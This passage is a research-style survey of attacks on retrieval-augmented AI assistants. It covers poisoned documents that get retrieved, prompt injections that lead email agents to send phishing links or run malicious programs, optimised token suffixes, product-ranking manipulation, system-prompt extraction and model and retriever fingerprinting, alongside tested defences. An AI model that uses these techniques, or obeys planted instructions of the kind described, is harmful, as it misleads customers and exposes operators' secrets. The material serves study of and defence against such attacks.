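An attacker who guesses the wrong reranker seems to lose this advantage. The table compares P2A texts, which aren't tuned to any reranker, with P3A texts tuned to one reranker and tested on another. All results are for Llama3-8B.

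| Dataset and target reranker | P2A, no tuning | P3A, tuned to the other reranker |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MiniLM | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| MS MARCO, ELECTRA | 51.2% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA, MiniLM | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA, ELECTRA | 67.4% | 65.8% |

The comparison suggests that P3A's well-written passage transfers to unfamiliar rerankers and that the character edits add nothing, although *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* presents these results as strong transferability. Hiding the reranker therefore puts the attacker at some disadvantage, but a simple text written without knowledge of the reranker still succeeds in many cases.

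Two changes to the retrieval settings also made the attacks less successful. When the researchers replaced the dense retriever with BM25, P2A's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 63.0% to 40.8% and P3A's from 72.2% to 48.6%. When the retriever passed 100 candidates to the reranker instead of 40, P2A's success rate fell from 76.4% to 63.0%, because the reranker had more legitimate passages to choose from.

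### Separating retrieval from the attacker's goal

Chang and colleagues treat retrieval as a problem that an attacker can solve separately. They divide a planted text into two parts. One part, the payload *p*, carries the attacker's instruction or false claim. The other is a short prefix *x* that exists only to get the text retrieved. For an embedding model *e* and a target question *q*, the attacker looks for

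max_x cos( e(q), e(x‖p) )

where x‖p is the prefix followed by the payload. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must know the question and be able to send texts to the embedding model and receive their vectors.

The attacker runs the search without querying the assistant. The search starts with random prefixes, usually ten tokens long. In each round, the program scores 5,000 candidates, keeps the best fifth and makes their tokens more likely in the next round. Over 30 rounds, it computes at most 150,000 scores, which costs about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's small embedding model.

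A single planted text reached the top five for nearly every question on most of the 11 collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, it typically did so for more than 80% of questions with about 15 tokens. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was affected by how closely the legitimate documents matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

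The attack is much weaker when the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. Prefixes built for a small Qwen3 model got the text retrieved for only 10% of questions on OpenAI's model. Prefixes built for OpenAI's model averaged 74% on other models. But when the researchers moved such a prefix from the start of the text to position 20, retrieval on OpenAI's model fell from about 80% to almost zero. Document splitting could therefore be a problem for the attacker. If the shop's assistant indexed several reviews in one chunk, another customer's words might come before the prefix.

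To succeed, an attack must affect the model's answer as well as get its text retrieved, so Chang and colleagues measured both. In the simplest test, the planted text contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. Most of the 11 answering models did so nearly every time on most collections.

They then tested assistants that could search a user's emails, send messages and run programs. For each of ten common questions about these emails, they planted one malicious email. The table gives results for GPT-4o with the prefix alone and with the prefix plus a copy of the question.

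| Attacker's goal | Malicious email retrieved | Success, prefix alone | Success, prefix and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a chosen answer | 100% | 2% | 16% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 100% | 66% | 84% |
| Email all the user's contacts | 98–100% | 92% | 98% |
| Run a malicious program, one agent | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Run a malicious program, several agents | 100% | 72% | 80% |

The assistant retrieved the email almost every time, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 98%. The difference between the last two rows is especially large. Chang and colleagues adapted the payload for the second setting, but they also suggest that a code-running agent trusts a program passed on by another agent because it never sees the email the program came from. So an operator can't infer the risk from the retrieval rate or from a test on a simpler assistant.

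These experiments used only embedding-based retrieval. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the attack against rerankers or hybrid search, either of which might weaken it. A reranker should give a low score to a meaningless prefix followed by an unrelated instruction. The closest evidence is the prompt injection result in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, where success fell from 67.2% to 2.4%, although that attack used a copied question instead of an optimised prefix.

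### Adding more correct documents

The results on competition suggest that having several documents with the correct answer in the collection could be a defence, without changing any component. A planted text would then compete with more documents for a place in the prompt, and the prompt would be more likely to contain evidence against it.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is the broadest test of this idea. In 2025, the researchers ran 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets, then added a medium or large number of texts with correct answers to each collection. The assistant used the Contriever retriever, k = 5 and GPT-4o mini. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions.

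| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, the assistant usually retrieved only one correct text in its top five when there was no attack, which left four places for planted texts. The expanded collections supplied more correct texts, with higher similarity to the question. CorruptRAG-AK held up best because it is designed to make each planted text effective even when few are retrieved. On the large version of MS MARCO, it still succeeded 44% of the time.

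Correct documents take up places among the retrieved results, and they also give the answering model evidence against the planted texts. On the expanded collections, raising k brought more planted texts into the prompt, but most of the attacks became no more successful, apparently because the model had enough correct evidence to resist them.

De Stefano and colleagues found that adding correct documents protected a system less when the attacker could also add more false ones. They took 20 of their questions, planted up to six false documents for each and added correct pages found through Google. With six false documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time against one correct document, 55% against two and 45% against four.

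Redundancy also won't protect every fact equally. The shop's 30-day return period probably appears in its policy, its delivery page and several help articles, but the fact that one jacket runs a size small may appear in only one review. An attacker who can choose the target would do better to pick a fact that appears in only one place.

### Why the studies disagree

The attacks tested by De Stefano and colleagues had relatively low success rates to begin with, so there was less room for them to fall. Their plain documents succeeded 19% of the time under the default settings, and the best optimised attack 39%. Most attacks in the 2026 reranker study started above 65% because they were very good at getting retrieved, and the reranker removed much of that advantage. The success rate of plain disinformation, that study's nearest equivalent to De Stefano's plain documents, fell by only 9 percentage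 points. Confundo's success rate also fell by only 10 points when a reranker was added, perhaps because its training rewards fluent text and a convincing claim as well as similarity to the question.

Document length matters too. De Stefano and colleagues planted whole documents, and about two of the six chunks that reached the model came from them, so a split in one place would not necessarily have ruined the attack. They tested chunks of 400 to 1,800 characters, while Nie and colleagues used 128 to 512. In ordinary English, 512 characters is about 130 tokens, far below OpenAI's default of 800. Splitting may therefore have weakened the attacks more in Nie and colleagues' experiments than it would in a typical commercial assistant. The reranker study didn't need to split documents because it used collections of ready-made passages, which average about 79 words in Natural Questions.

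The effect of k, the number of chunks passed to the model, can depend heavily on the rest of the test. Low values helped the attacker in De Stefano and colleagues' experiments. But with a reranker and five planted texts, P2A did worst at k = 1, with a success rate of 40.2% on Natural Questions, because a planted text had to outrank every other passage. In the 2025 benchmark, k made little difference to most attacks on the original version of Natural Questions, since raising it mainly added irrelevant passages. An operator could not recommend any value of k as safer without knowing how many correct and false documents are competing.

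The studies also measure success differently. De Stefano and colleagues report answers that contain both the true and the false claim as a separate category, whereas success in the reranker study depends on whether the false answer appears in the first sentence of the model's response. An answer such as "90 days, although the policy says 30" would be ambiguous in De Stefano and colleagues' study but could count as a success in the reranker study.

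The researchers didn't all tune their settings for accuracy. De Stefano and colleagues mostly started from defaults, and rejected the BGE reranker because it halved the number of correct answers. That loss may have come from how their prototype used the model, since Nie and colleagues used a reranker from the same family in some of their tests and found their full pipeline about as accurate as the simple one. In the 2026 reranker study, fine-tuning the rerankers for each dataset improved ordinary answers and blocked many attacks. An operator considering a reranker should therefore tune it on the assistant's own documents before testing it, and measure both the attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy without an attack.

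## Does an unknown prompt template stop an attack?

After reranking, the assistant inserts the remaining chunks into a prompt template, among instructions and other passages that an attacker can't see. A string of tokens that a program optimised for one template often fails in another. A passage that persuades by its meaning is more likely to keep working, although the operator's instructions can still make the model less likely to rely on retrieved text.

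### Why the same text gets a different response

A language model calculates the probability of each new token from all the tokens before it. Two shops that use the same model can therefore get different answers from the same jacket review if the rest of their prompts differ.

The wording of the operator's instructions can greatly affect how a model performs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews tests of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing an instruction changed the models' scores and ranking. In other tests it covers, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 percentage points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Changes that a human reader would barely notice also matter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier research in which changing only spacing, separators and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. More capable models were less sensitive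 to formatting, but it still affected them.

The response also depends on the chat template, a fixed format with special markers for the start and end of the system prompt, the user's message and the output of tools. Each model family has its own chat template, which wraps the content supplied by the operator's prompt template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), wrapping a maths question in the model's chat template was enough to lower accuracy. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that injected instructions succeeded more often when their formatting resembled the target's own chat template. An attacker who doesn't know the model is therefore at a disadvantage.

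Models are also sensitive to the order of items in a list. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) put one product first, tenth or twentieth in a list and left the other products as they were. DeepSeek-R1 ranked the product noticeably higher when it was listed first.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of formatting questions across 140,000 responses and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer. A customer might have understood some of the responses from which the program couldn't extract one.

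### Why optimised tokens depend on the template

Many attacks use a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The program starts with a string of tokens and uses the model's gradients to find replacements that would make a chosen reply more likely. It then tests some of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, write the objective as

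max_x P( y* | C(x_fixed, x) )

Here *x* is the attacker's string, *y\** is the chosen reply, and x_fixed is everything the attacker doesn't control, such as the system prompt and the user's question. C combines *x* and x_fixed into one prompt. The program fits *x* to one x_fixed, and the result often looks like gibberish. If the operator changes a few words of x_fixed, the string may no longer produce *y\**.

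The attacker's chosen reply can also cause a problem, because it is often just the opening words of a compliant response. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes failures with a template that suggested reasoning before acting. The template made the model more likely to begin with a phrase about its goal than with the attacker's chosen words.

The tokens can also change, because the attacker plants ordinary characters and the target's software divides them into tokens again, sometimes differently from how the program did. Hofer and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding strings that didn't turn back into the same tokens.

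Long optimisation can make an attack string too specialised to work well on other requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested strings optimised to make Mistral-7B comply with one harmful request on other harmful requests. On average, they worked on 51.3% of these, but the strings that fitted their original request poorly worked on 71.3%. The researchers suspect that the closely fitted strings had adapted to the exact tokens of the original request. However, the results varied greatly between models, and the experiment changed the user's request, not the system prompt.

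A fluent false claim depends less on the details of the prompt template. For example, "The shop accepts returns for 90 days" means the same thing whether the system prompt is polite or terse.

### Fifteen ways to raise a product in a ranking

Suppose manufacturers write the descriptions of the rain jackets in the shop, and a customer asks the assistant to recommend one. A manufacturer wants its jacket to come first but doesn't know the prompt the assistant uses to rank them. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of improving a product's position in such a ranking. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing one's own text so that an AI system shows it more prominently.

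The benchmark has 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. Each item served once as the target, which gave 729 targets. The main ranking model was Llama-3.1-8B, and it received the same ranking prompt for every method. Because models favour certain positions, the researchers shuffled each list into ten random orders and took the target's median rank, before and after editing its description. For a list of L items, the normalised rank gain is

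NRG = (r_before − r_after) / (L − 1)

limited to values between −1 and 1. A jacket that rises from seventh to fourth in a list of ten has a gain of 3/9, or 0.33. A move from last to first gives 1.

Three of the methods (STS, RAF and StealthRank) use the ranker's weights to optimise a short suffix, which the attacker adds to the description. In Zero-Shot, a language model writes a persuasive suffix in one attempt. Ten other methods have a model rewrite the whole description in a certain style, for example with more statistics or quotations, without access to the ranker. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) also has a model write suffixes, but it tests them on the deployed ranker and further develops the ones that produce the best ranks.

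Every method except TAP was tested for prompt transfer, meaning with a prompt template that the attacker hadn't optimised the attack for. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B for the six strongest rewriting styles and the five other methods.

| Method | Access to the ranker | Rank gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | Weights | 0.013 | 0% |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 6% |
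| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 10% |
| Zero-Shot | None | 0.053 | 7% |
| Rewrite: guidance for AI readers | None | 0.079 | 15% |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 9% |
| Rewrite: statistics | None | 0.090 | 10% |
| Rewrite: citations | None | 0.098 | 12% |
| Rewrite: quotations | None | 0.105 | 15% |
| Rewrite: all styles combined | None | 0.125 | 22% |
| TAP | Feedback under the deployed prompt | 0.179 | 24% |

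In a list of ten, suffixes optimised using the model's weights raised a product by at most 0.3 places on average. The six rewrites raised it by 0.7 to 1.1 places, and TAP raised it by 1.6. Access to the weights therefore helped an attacker who didn't know the prompt less than a good rewrite did.

Product order doesn't explain the poor results of the three weight-based methods, since all of them shuffled the list during optimisation. Their results do depend on how they are averaged. Nimase and colleagues counted each of their five datasets equally. Counting every target equally instead raises RAF's gain from 0.026 to 0.097, because RAF did well on the largest dataset. RAF would then beat Zero-Shot and one of the six rewrites, but not TAP or the other five rewrites.

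TAP and Zero-Shot used the same model to write their suffixes, so the difference between 0.053 and 0.179 shows the value of searching with feedback. TAP's lead over the best rewrite was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the two were about equal when GPT-4o mini was the ranker. A manufacturer who can't query the assistant may therefore lose little by rewriting the description instead.

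The optimised suffixes were also the easiest to catch. Nimase and colleagues had a language model judge whether each description was manipulative, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the originals. When they replaced the flagged texts with the originals, the weight-based methods lost all their gains, while the combined rewrite's gain fell only from 0.125 to 0.108. An operator who tests a filter only on optimised suffixes would overestimate how well it works.

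### The same suffixes under another evaluation script

A second test of StealthRank gives the clearest evidence that an attack's results depend on the setup. Nimase and colleagues took suffixes that StealthRank's published software had produced and scored the same texts on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, first with that software's evaluation script and then with their own.

| Dataset | Targets | Rank gain, StealthRank's script | Rank gain, shared script |
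|---|---|---|---|
| Ragroll | 399 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| RewriteToRank | 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| C-SEO Bench | 60 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 40 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| STSData | 30 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| All five, weighted equally | 729 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

StealthRank has a higher average gain than TAP's 0.179 under its own script, but a lower one than any of the six rewrites under the shared script. Two of the four researchers behind the benchmark also worked on StealthRank, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

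The fall from 0.25 to 0.05 doesn't measure the effect of an unknown prompt alone, because several things changed at once. StealthRank's script used the chat template of an older model, Llama-2, and its product format and question wording differed from the shared script's. The shared script also took the median over ten orderings. Nobody has tested these changes separately.

The chat template probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers optimised new suffixes with the correct template for Llama-3.1, the gain under the shared script was 0.031, compared with 0.051 for the suffixes from the unmodified software. Each set came from only one optimisation run, so the difference could be chance, but correcting the template didn't restore the original result.

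RAF's results also suggest that the prompt can matter more than the model. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which introduced RAF, suffixes optimised on Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well on three other small models, where the target's average rank was at most 0.55 places worse. On GPT-5.1, however, the average rank fell from 3.37 to 5.76. In the shared benchmark, RAF gained little even on the Llama model the attacker had optimised it for.

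### Is the unseen prompt really the cause?

The benchmark doesn't include a gradient attack optimised on the deployed prompt, which would be the most direct comparison. Without one, the suffixes could be weak because the optimisation method is poor, because the prompt is unfamiliar, or both. Hofer and colleagues give some reason to suspect the method. They tested attacks on AI agents with access to email, calendars and bank accounts, and assumed that the attacker knew the prompt template. Against Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation with a reasonable amount of computing power. TAP also used GPT-5 to write its attacks, whereas in the ranking benchmark it used a model no stronger than the target.

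The benchmark doesn't include a gradient attack optimised over many prompts either, although such attacks exist. *Neural Exec* (2024) assumes that the attacker knows neither the operator's task nor how the template incorporates the planted text. It searches for tokens that work on average over a collection of prompts, applying the average-case objective described earlier. It also varies the text around the planted instruction and avoids line breaks because many text splitters cut at them.

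The benchmark's measurements had other limits. The STS software produced valid suffixes for only one dataset, so its result rests on 30 targets. The product list was fixed, so every edited description was certain to appear in the prompt. In the shop's assistant, a suffix could also prevent a jacket from being retrieved. All the tests ran offline, not on live search products.

The researchers also tested the rewrites under only one ranking prompt, so their results don't show that rewriting works under other prompts. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) used a different ranking prompt and newer models, and most of its 15 rewriting styles made products rank lower. An authoritative tone raised products by about 0.7 places in a list of ten in the other benchmark, but in *E-GEO* it lowered them by 1.4 places on GPT-5 and 0.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *E-GEO* prompt told the ranker to move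 manipulative descriptions down, which may explain part of the difference, but the models, product descriptions and exact rewriting instructions also differed.

Bagga and colleagues then used a program to revise the rewriting instructions based on feedback from four rankers, and tested the results on GPT-5 and Claude, which weren't among the four. Most of the instructions did better than before, but largely because the originals had done so badly. On GPT-5, only four of the 15 revised versions raised a product's rank, by 0.11 places at most. The test changed the model but kept the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether the instructions would work under a different prompt.

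### Recognising a model behind someone else's system prompt

Companies that release language models face a problem similar to the attacker's. Someone may use a model in breach of its licence and hide it behind their own system prompt. The owner can recognise it with a fingerprint, a question to which this model gives a chosen reply and other models don't. The owner must get this reply through a system prompt they have never seen.

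In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and use GCG to optimise a string of 64 tokens, so their method is close to a token-by-token attack. They tested fingerprints for Llama-2-7B under nine system prompts, including a general assistant, a tax adviser, a program that always replies in JSON (a data format) and Shakespeare. The table shows how often the model gave the chosen reply, with means calculated from the published rates for each prompt.

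| What the optimisation used | Standard test | Mean under nine system prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one template | 78% | 26% | 18–48% |
| Several related models | 83% | 35% | 22–56% |
| Several chat templates | 90% | 48% | 26–72% |
| A second, pruned model and two templates | 98% | 86% | 72–96% |

A fingerprint optimised for one template lost two thirds of its success under the new system prompts. Optimising over several chat templates raised the success rate from 26% to 48%, even though those templates varied the chat format and the test varied the system prompt. The best version also used a pruned model, which has some of its parameters removed. Wang, Xu and colleagues can't fully explain why pruning helped so much, and say that their method can't guarantee success under arbitrary templates.

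When the researchers randomly deleted 5% of the characters in the input, even the best fingerprint's success rate fell to 26%, and at 10% it fell to zero. An attacker's string that survives an unknown template could still fail if a splitter or a paraphrasing step changes it.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, instead train the model itself to give the chosen replies, which serve as its fingerprint. They tested the fingerprint with seven system prompts, including one that tells the model to talk like a pirate and one that tells it to refuse any question that isn't about the weather. These two prompts made the fingerprint fail on every model tested when the training data lacked varied system prompts. After varied prompts were added to the training data, the model gave the expected reply with an average probability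 of over 99% for questions made of random tokens and 82.8% for natural questions.

Training with six system prompts gave enough variety for random questions, but natural questions needed more. Russinovich and colleagues also tested another team's fingerprint. It worked perfectly with a standard assistant prompt, but its success rate fell below 10% with prompts that changed the model's style.

### How far the comparison with attacks goes

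SRAF's evidence is more relevant to attackers because the owner changes only the input. It suggests that the weak gradient suffixes in the ranking benchmark could improve if an attacker optimised them over many templates. Hofer and colleagues similarly found that injections optimised over many user tasks did as well as those made for a single task, or better. But injections optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so optimising over many prompts may not help if the attacker's model is too different from the target.

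Chain & Hash shows less about attacks, because an attacker who posts a review can't train the shop's model. A model's owner also knows its original weights and types the fingerprint question directly into the chat, whereas a planted document has to be retrieved and then compete with other passages. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), retrieved passages can interfere with fingerprints too, but neither SRAF nor Chain & Hash was tested with retrieval.

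Owners can also ask many questions. Russinovich and colleagues recognise a model as theirs if it gives at least two of ten expected replies. If each reply had an independent 26% chance, the model would pass about 78% of the time. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, look for a faint statistical pattern across 1,000 replies, which they could still detect under every system prompt they tried. An attacker can't combine replies to different customers in this way, so an attack that works 26% of the time misleads about a quarter of the customers.

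The instructions in the hidden system prompt may make the biggest difference. None of SRAF's nine prompts told the model to distrust its input. In the tests by Dai and colleagues described earlier, a prompt telling the model to check the retrieved text roughly halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, even though that attack uses readable claims rather than optimised tokens. Varying the chat format during optimisation wouldn't prepare an attacker for such a prompt. They would have to include sceptical instructions in the templates and find a text that still convinces the model.

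## Can outsiders discover the hidden settings, and does secrecy protect them?

An attacker who could read the operator's instructions wouldn't have to prepare for every prompt an operator might write. Outsiders can read parts of a deployment configuration in the vendor's publications, in open-source code or in the assistant's replies, and can infer other parts from its behaviour. The system prompt leaks very often, and outsiders can frequently identify the model and the retriever too. How much secrecy still helps depends mainly on whether the attacker can use the assistant.

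### Settings that are already public

Some vendors publish their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI put the prompts of its Grok chatbot on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025. These prompts are for the vendors' own chat products, so an attacker wouldn't learn from them what the outdoor shop wrote for its assistant.

Open-source software can reveal much more. For example, anyone can read the system instructions of the coding agent Cline in its source code. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also points to public collections of prompts that people have extracted from closed products.

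Outsiders can also find default settings in the code. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reports that OpenWebUI, a popular open-source chat application with RAG, by default splits documents into 1,000-character chunks with an overlap of 100 characters and passes three chunks to the model. An attacker can install the same software to get an almost exact surrogate of any assistant whose operator kept the defaults.

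### Getting an assistant to repeat its system prompt

PLeak, which Hui and colleagues published in 2024, automated the theft of system prompts. The attacker collects stand-in system prompts and combines each with a stand-in model to simulate an application. A program then searches for a query *x* that makes all of these applications repeat their own prompts. Let *D_s* be the set of stand-in prompts and |s| the length of a prompt *s* in tokens. The program minimises

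L(x) = − Σ_{s∈D_s} (1/|s|) · log P( s | s‖x )

where s‖x is the prompt followed by the query, and P is the probability that the stand-in model replies with the prompt. This is another average-case objective. The attacker hopes that a query which works on many known prompts will also work on the hidden one.

A long prompt is difficult to extract word for word, so the program starts by targeting the first few tokens of each prompt and gradually adds more. The attacker then sends several of the resulting queries to the real application and keeps the text that the answers have in common. To get past a filter that blocks answers containing the prompt, the attacker can make the model disguise its answer in a way that is easy to reverse.

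Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on 50 real applications on Poe and recovered the exact system prompt of 68% of them. Handwritten queries from earlier research recovered 20%, and methods adapted from attacks on safety training recovered 18%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer applications leak their prompts at least as readily. In June 2026, Yang, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* that they had tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity and purpose, and used attack queries already circulating in open-source security communities. In total, 1,064 applications (about 89%) leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5%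 by platform.

The researchers had no official copies of the prompts to compare with the answers. They asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise they sent the same query ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven answers agreed in meaning and two reviewers accepted the case. Agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation, since a model could generate a similar false prompt each time, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 1,064 cases.

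About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Every leaked prompt exposed how the application was supposed to work. In addition, 5.1% contained details of workflows and tools, 4.7% contained material from the knowledge base, and 1.6% contained access secrets such as passwords for other services. One popular travel planner's system prompt contained the developer's key for a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

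Some assistants place a coordinating model between the user and several specialised ones. The coordinator chooses a specialist and may rewrite the request, which can remove the attack from it. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* that existing extraction attacks, which ignore this rewriting, worked much less well on such systems. They then trained one model to strengthen the attack and another to wrap it so that it passed through the coordinator intact. In simulated systems, the request reached the intended specialist over 98% of the time, and extraction succeeded close to 80% of the time.

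### What the tested mitigations achieved

Yang and colleagues also tested seven existing defences and one of their own on three open models. They used 50 real-world system prompts, 200 attack queries per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored how much information leaked and the quality of ordinary answers, each from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

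| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Four other additions to the prompt's text | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks answers for leaks | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with learned vectors | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec, which also uses vectors instead of text | 1.1 | 4.4 |
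| AREA, Yang and colleagues' own defence | 1.4 | 7.1 |

The instructions that developers commonly add did little to prevent leaks. Replacing the prompt's text with vectors nearly eliminated leaks, but the vectors reproduced the prompt's instructions only partly, so ordinary answers got worse.

AREA keeps the prompt's text and tries to increase the model's attention to the instruction not to reveal it. In successful attacks, the model's attention had already shifted from this instruction to the attacker's query by the first token of the answer. AREA counteracts this shift by adding a short series of trained vectors after the instruction. It did well in most tests, but not against an attacker who refined queries over 90 rounds and could compare each answer with the real prompt. In that test, the answers leaked much of the prompt's meaning, mostly in paraphrase. A real attacker couldn't make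 this comparison, so the result is an upper bound on leakage.

Training the vectors requires access to the model's weights. The shop could add an instruction to its prompt today, but it would have to wait for its platform to offer something like AREA.

### Identifying the model from its answers

An attacker who knows which model an application uses can practise attacks on the same model, or download it if its weights are public. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that many models named the wrong developer, probably because their training data included text from other companies' models. A system prompt can also give the model a false name.

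LLMmap instead compares a set of answers with the typical answers of known models. Its questions have to satisfy two conditions. Let M_v(q; c) be the answer of model version *v* to question *q* in an application with settings *c*, and let *d* measure the difference between two answers. A good question has a high value of

E_{v,v′} [ d( M_v(q), M_v′(q) ) ]

and a low value of

E_{c,c′} [ d( M_v(q; c), M_v(q; c′) ) ]

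The questions should draw different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever the operator's settings. Pasquini and colleagues chose eight questions from about 50 candidates. Some were about the model's origins, and others tested how it refuses harmful requests, discusses ethical questions or handles malformed input. They then trained a small neural network to recognise each model from its eight answers.

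The researchers tested 42 models in simulated applications with varied system prompts, randomness settings and, in some cases, retrieved passages or instructions to reason step by step. None of these prompts or templates had been used to train LLMmap. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and most of its errors there were mistaking the model for a close relative, such as a fine-tuned version of it.

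The result is weaker evidence about RAG than the headline suggests, because only about 20% of the simulated applications used retrieval or step-by-step reasoning, and the retrieved passages were random extracts from a question-answering dataset. An assistant allowed to discuss only jackets and refunds would be harder to identify, because it might refuse most of the eight questions.

Newer tests confirm that realistic prompts are a problem for LLMmap. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, ten of them long prompts in the style of commercial services. LLMmap identified the model 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from a single general prompt, and 57.4% when they came from the other prompts in the test. The second figure is fairer, because LLMmap's designers meant it to learn from many configurations. A filter for off-topic questions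 also rejected 133 of 144 attempts to use LLMmap's questions.

AdaptPrint avoids this filter by asking about the application's own subject. It then gives candidate models part of the application's answer and compares their continuations with the rest, assuming that a model tends to continue its own text in the same way. It also asks follow-up questions. With three initial questions, it picked the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time, and the filter rejected only three of its 54 questions. A narrow, strict system prompt therefore defeats a fixed questionnaire more easily than one that adapts to the service.

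### Identifying the retriever

Garra and colleagues found a way to identify an assistant's retriever from its answers alone, although the retriever seems better hidden than the model because customers never see its scores. Their method uses the fact that attacks tuned to one retriever often fail on another. For each candidate retriever, they optimised ten queries to make it fetch passages about Harry Potter in response to an unrelated question. If the assistant's answer was about Harry Potter, it was probably using that retriever.

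The queries were very specific to their intended retriever, where an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 on other retrievers. The researchers tested 53 retrievers but gave the attacker only 19 as candidates, so the correct result for the other 34 was "unknown". In a simple RAG system, the method gave the correct result for 49 of the 53 (92.5%), using 190 queries per system.

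They then tried it on their own installation of OpenWebUI, with document splitting, query rewriting and a reranker all switched on. The method was right for 44 of 53 retrievers, or 83.0%. Always answering "unknown" would have been right for 64%, so the results for candidates and non-candidates are more informative separately. The method identified 16 of the 19 candidates and correctly answered "unknown" for 28 of the 34 others.

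Query rewriting hindered the method most. It reduced the share of queries for which all three retrieved passages were about Harry Potter from 96% to 84%, even though the attacker had first asked the assistant to leave the query unchanged. Reranking had little effect.

The OpenWebUI test had an unusually convenient collection, containing only a Harry Potter novel and computer science textbooks. An attacker targeting the shop's assistant would have to find two topics just as easy to tell apart, perhaps tent repairs and gift cards. Garra and colleagues also tested only systems that rely mainly on embeddings, so the method might not work on the hybrid search that many commercial platforms use.

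### Learning how an assistant behaves without seeing its instructions

Operators can block requests for the system prompt, but not the ordinary tasks the assistant exists to perform. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *Daydreaming* to copy hidden "skills", packages of instructions, reference data and scripts that an AI agent loads for specialised work. The attacker saw only a short public description of the skill and the results of each task. It repeatedly formed several theories about the hidden rules, then submitted a task for which the theories predicted different results.

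This took about 32 tasks per skill. Tsai and colleagues measured how many intermediate checks an agent passed on five new tasks, first without any skill and then with the original. The copied skills closed 36% to 87% of the gap between those two scores, depending on the model behind the service. They closed less of the gap in whole tasks completed, 18% to 73%.

The exact settings mostly stayed hidden. In one set of copies, the attacker recovered one of 104 numerical constants exactly and five to within 1%. In principle, a single cutoff is easy to find. If the attacker can vary a quantity between 0 and 1 and see whether it is above the cutoff, halving the remaining range with each task locates the cutoff to within 2^−(B+1) after B tasks, or about 0.0005 after ten. But real skills contain many interacting rules, and the attacker may not know which quantity to vary.

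Tsai and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably tell two skills apart if they produce the same results for every possible series of tasks. The same is true of deployment configurations, so if two chunk sizes lead to identical answers, a customer can't find out which one the shop uses.

The setting can still matter to an attack, because a rewriter that uses saved preferences may rewrite the victim's question differently from the attacker's.

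### What stays hidden once the system prompt is known?

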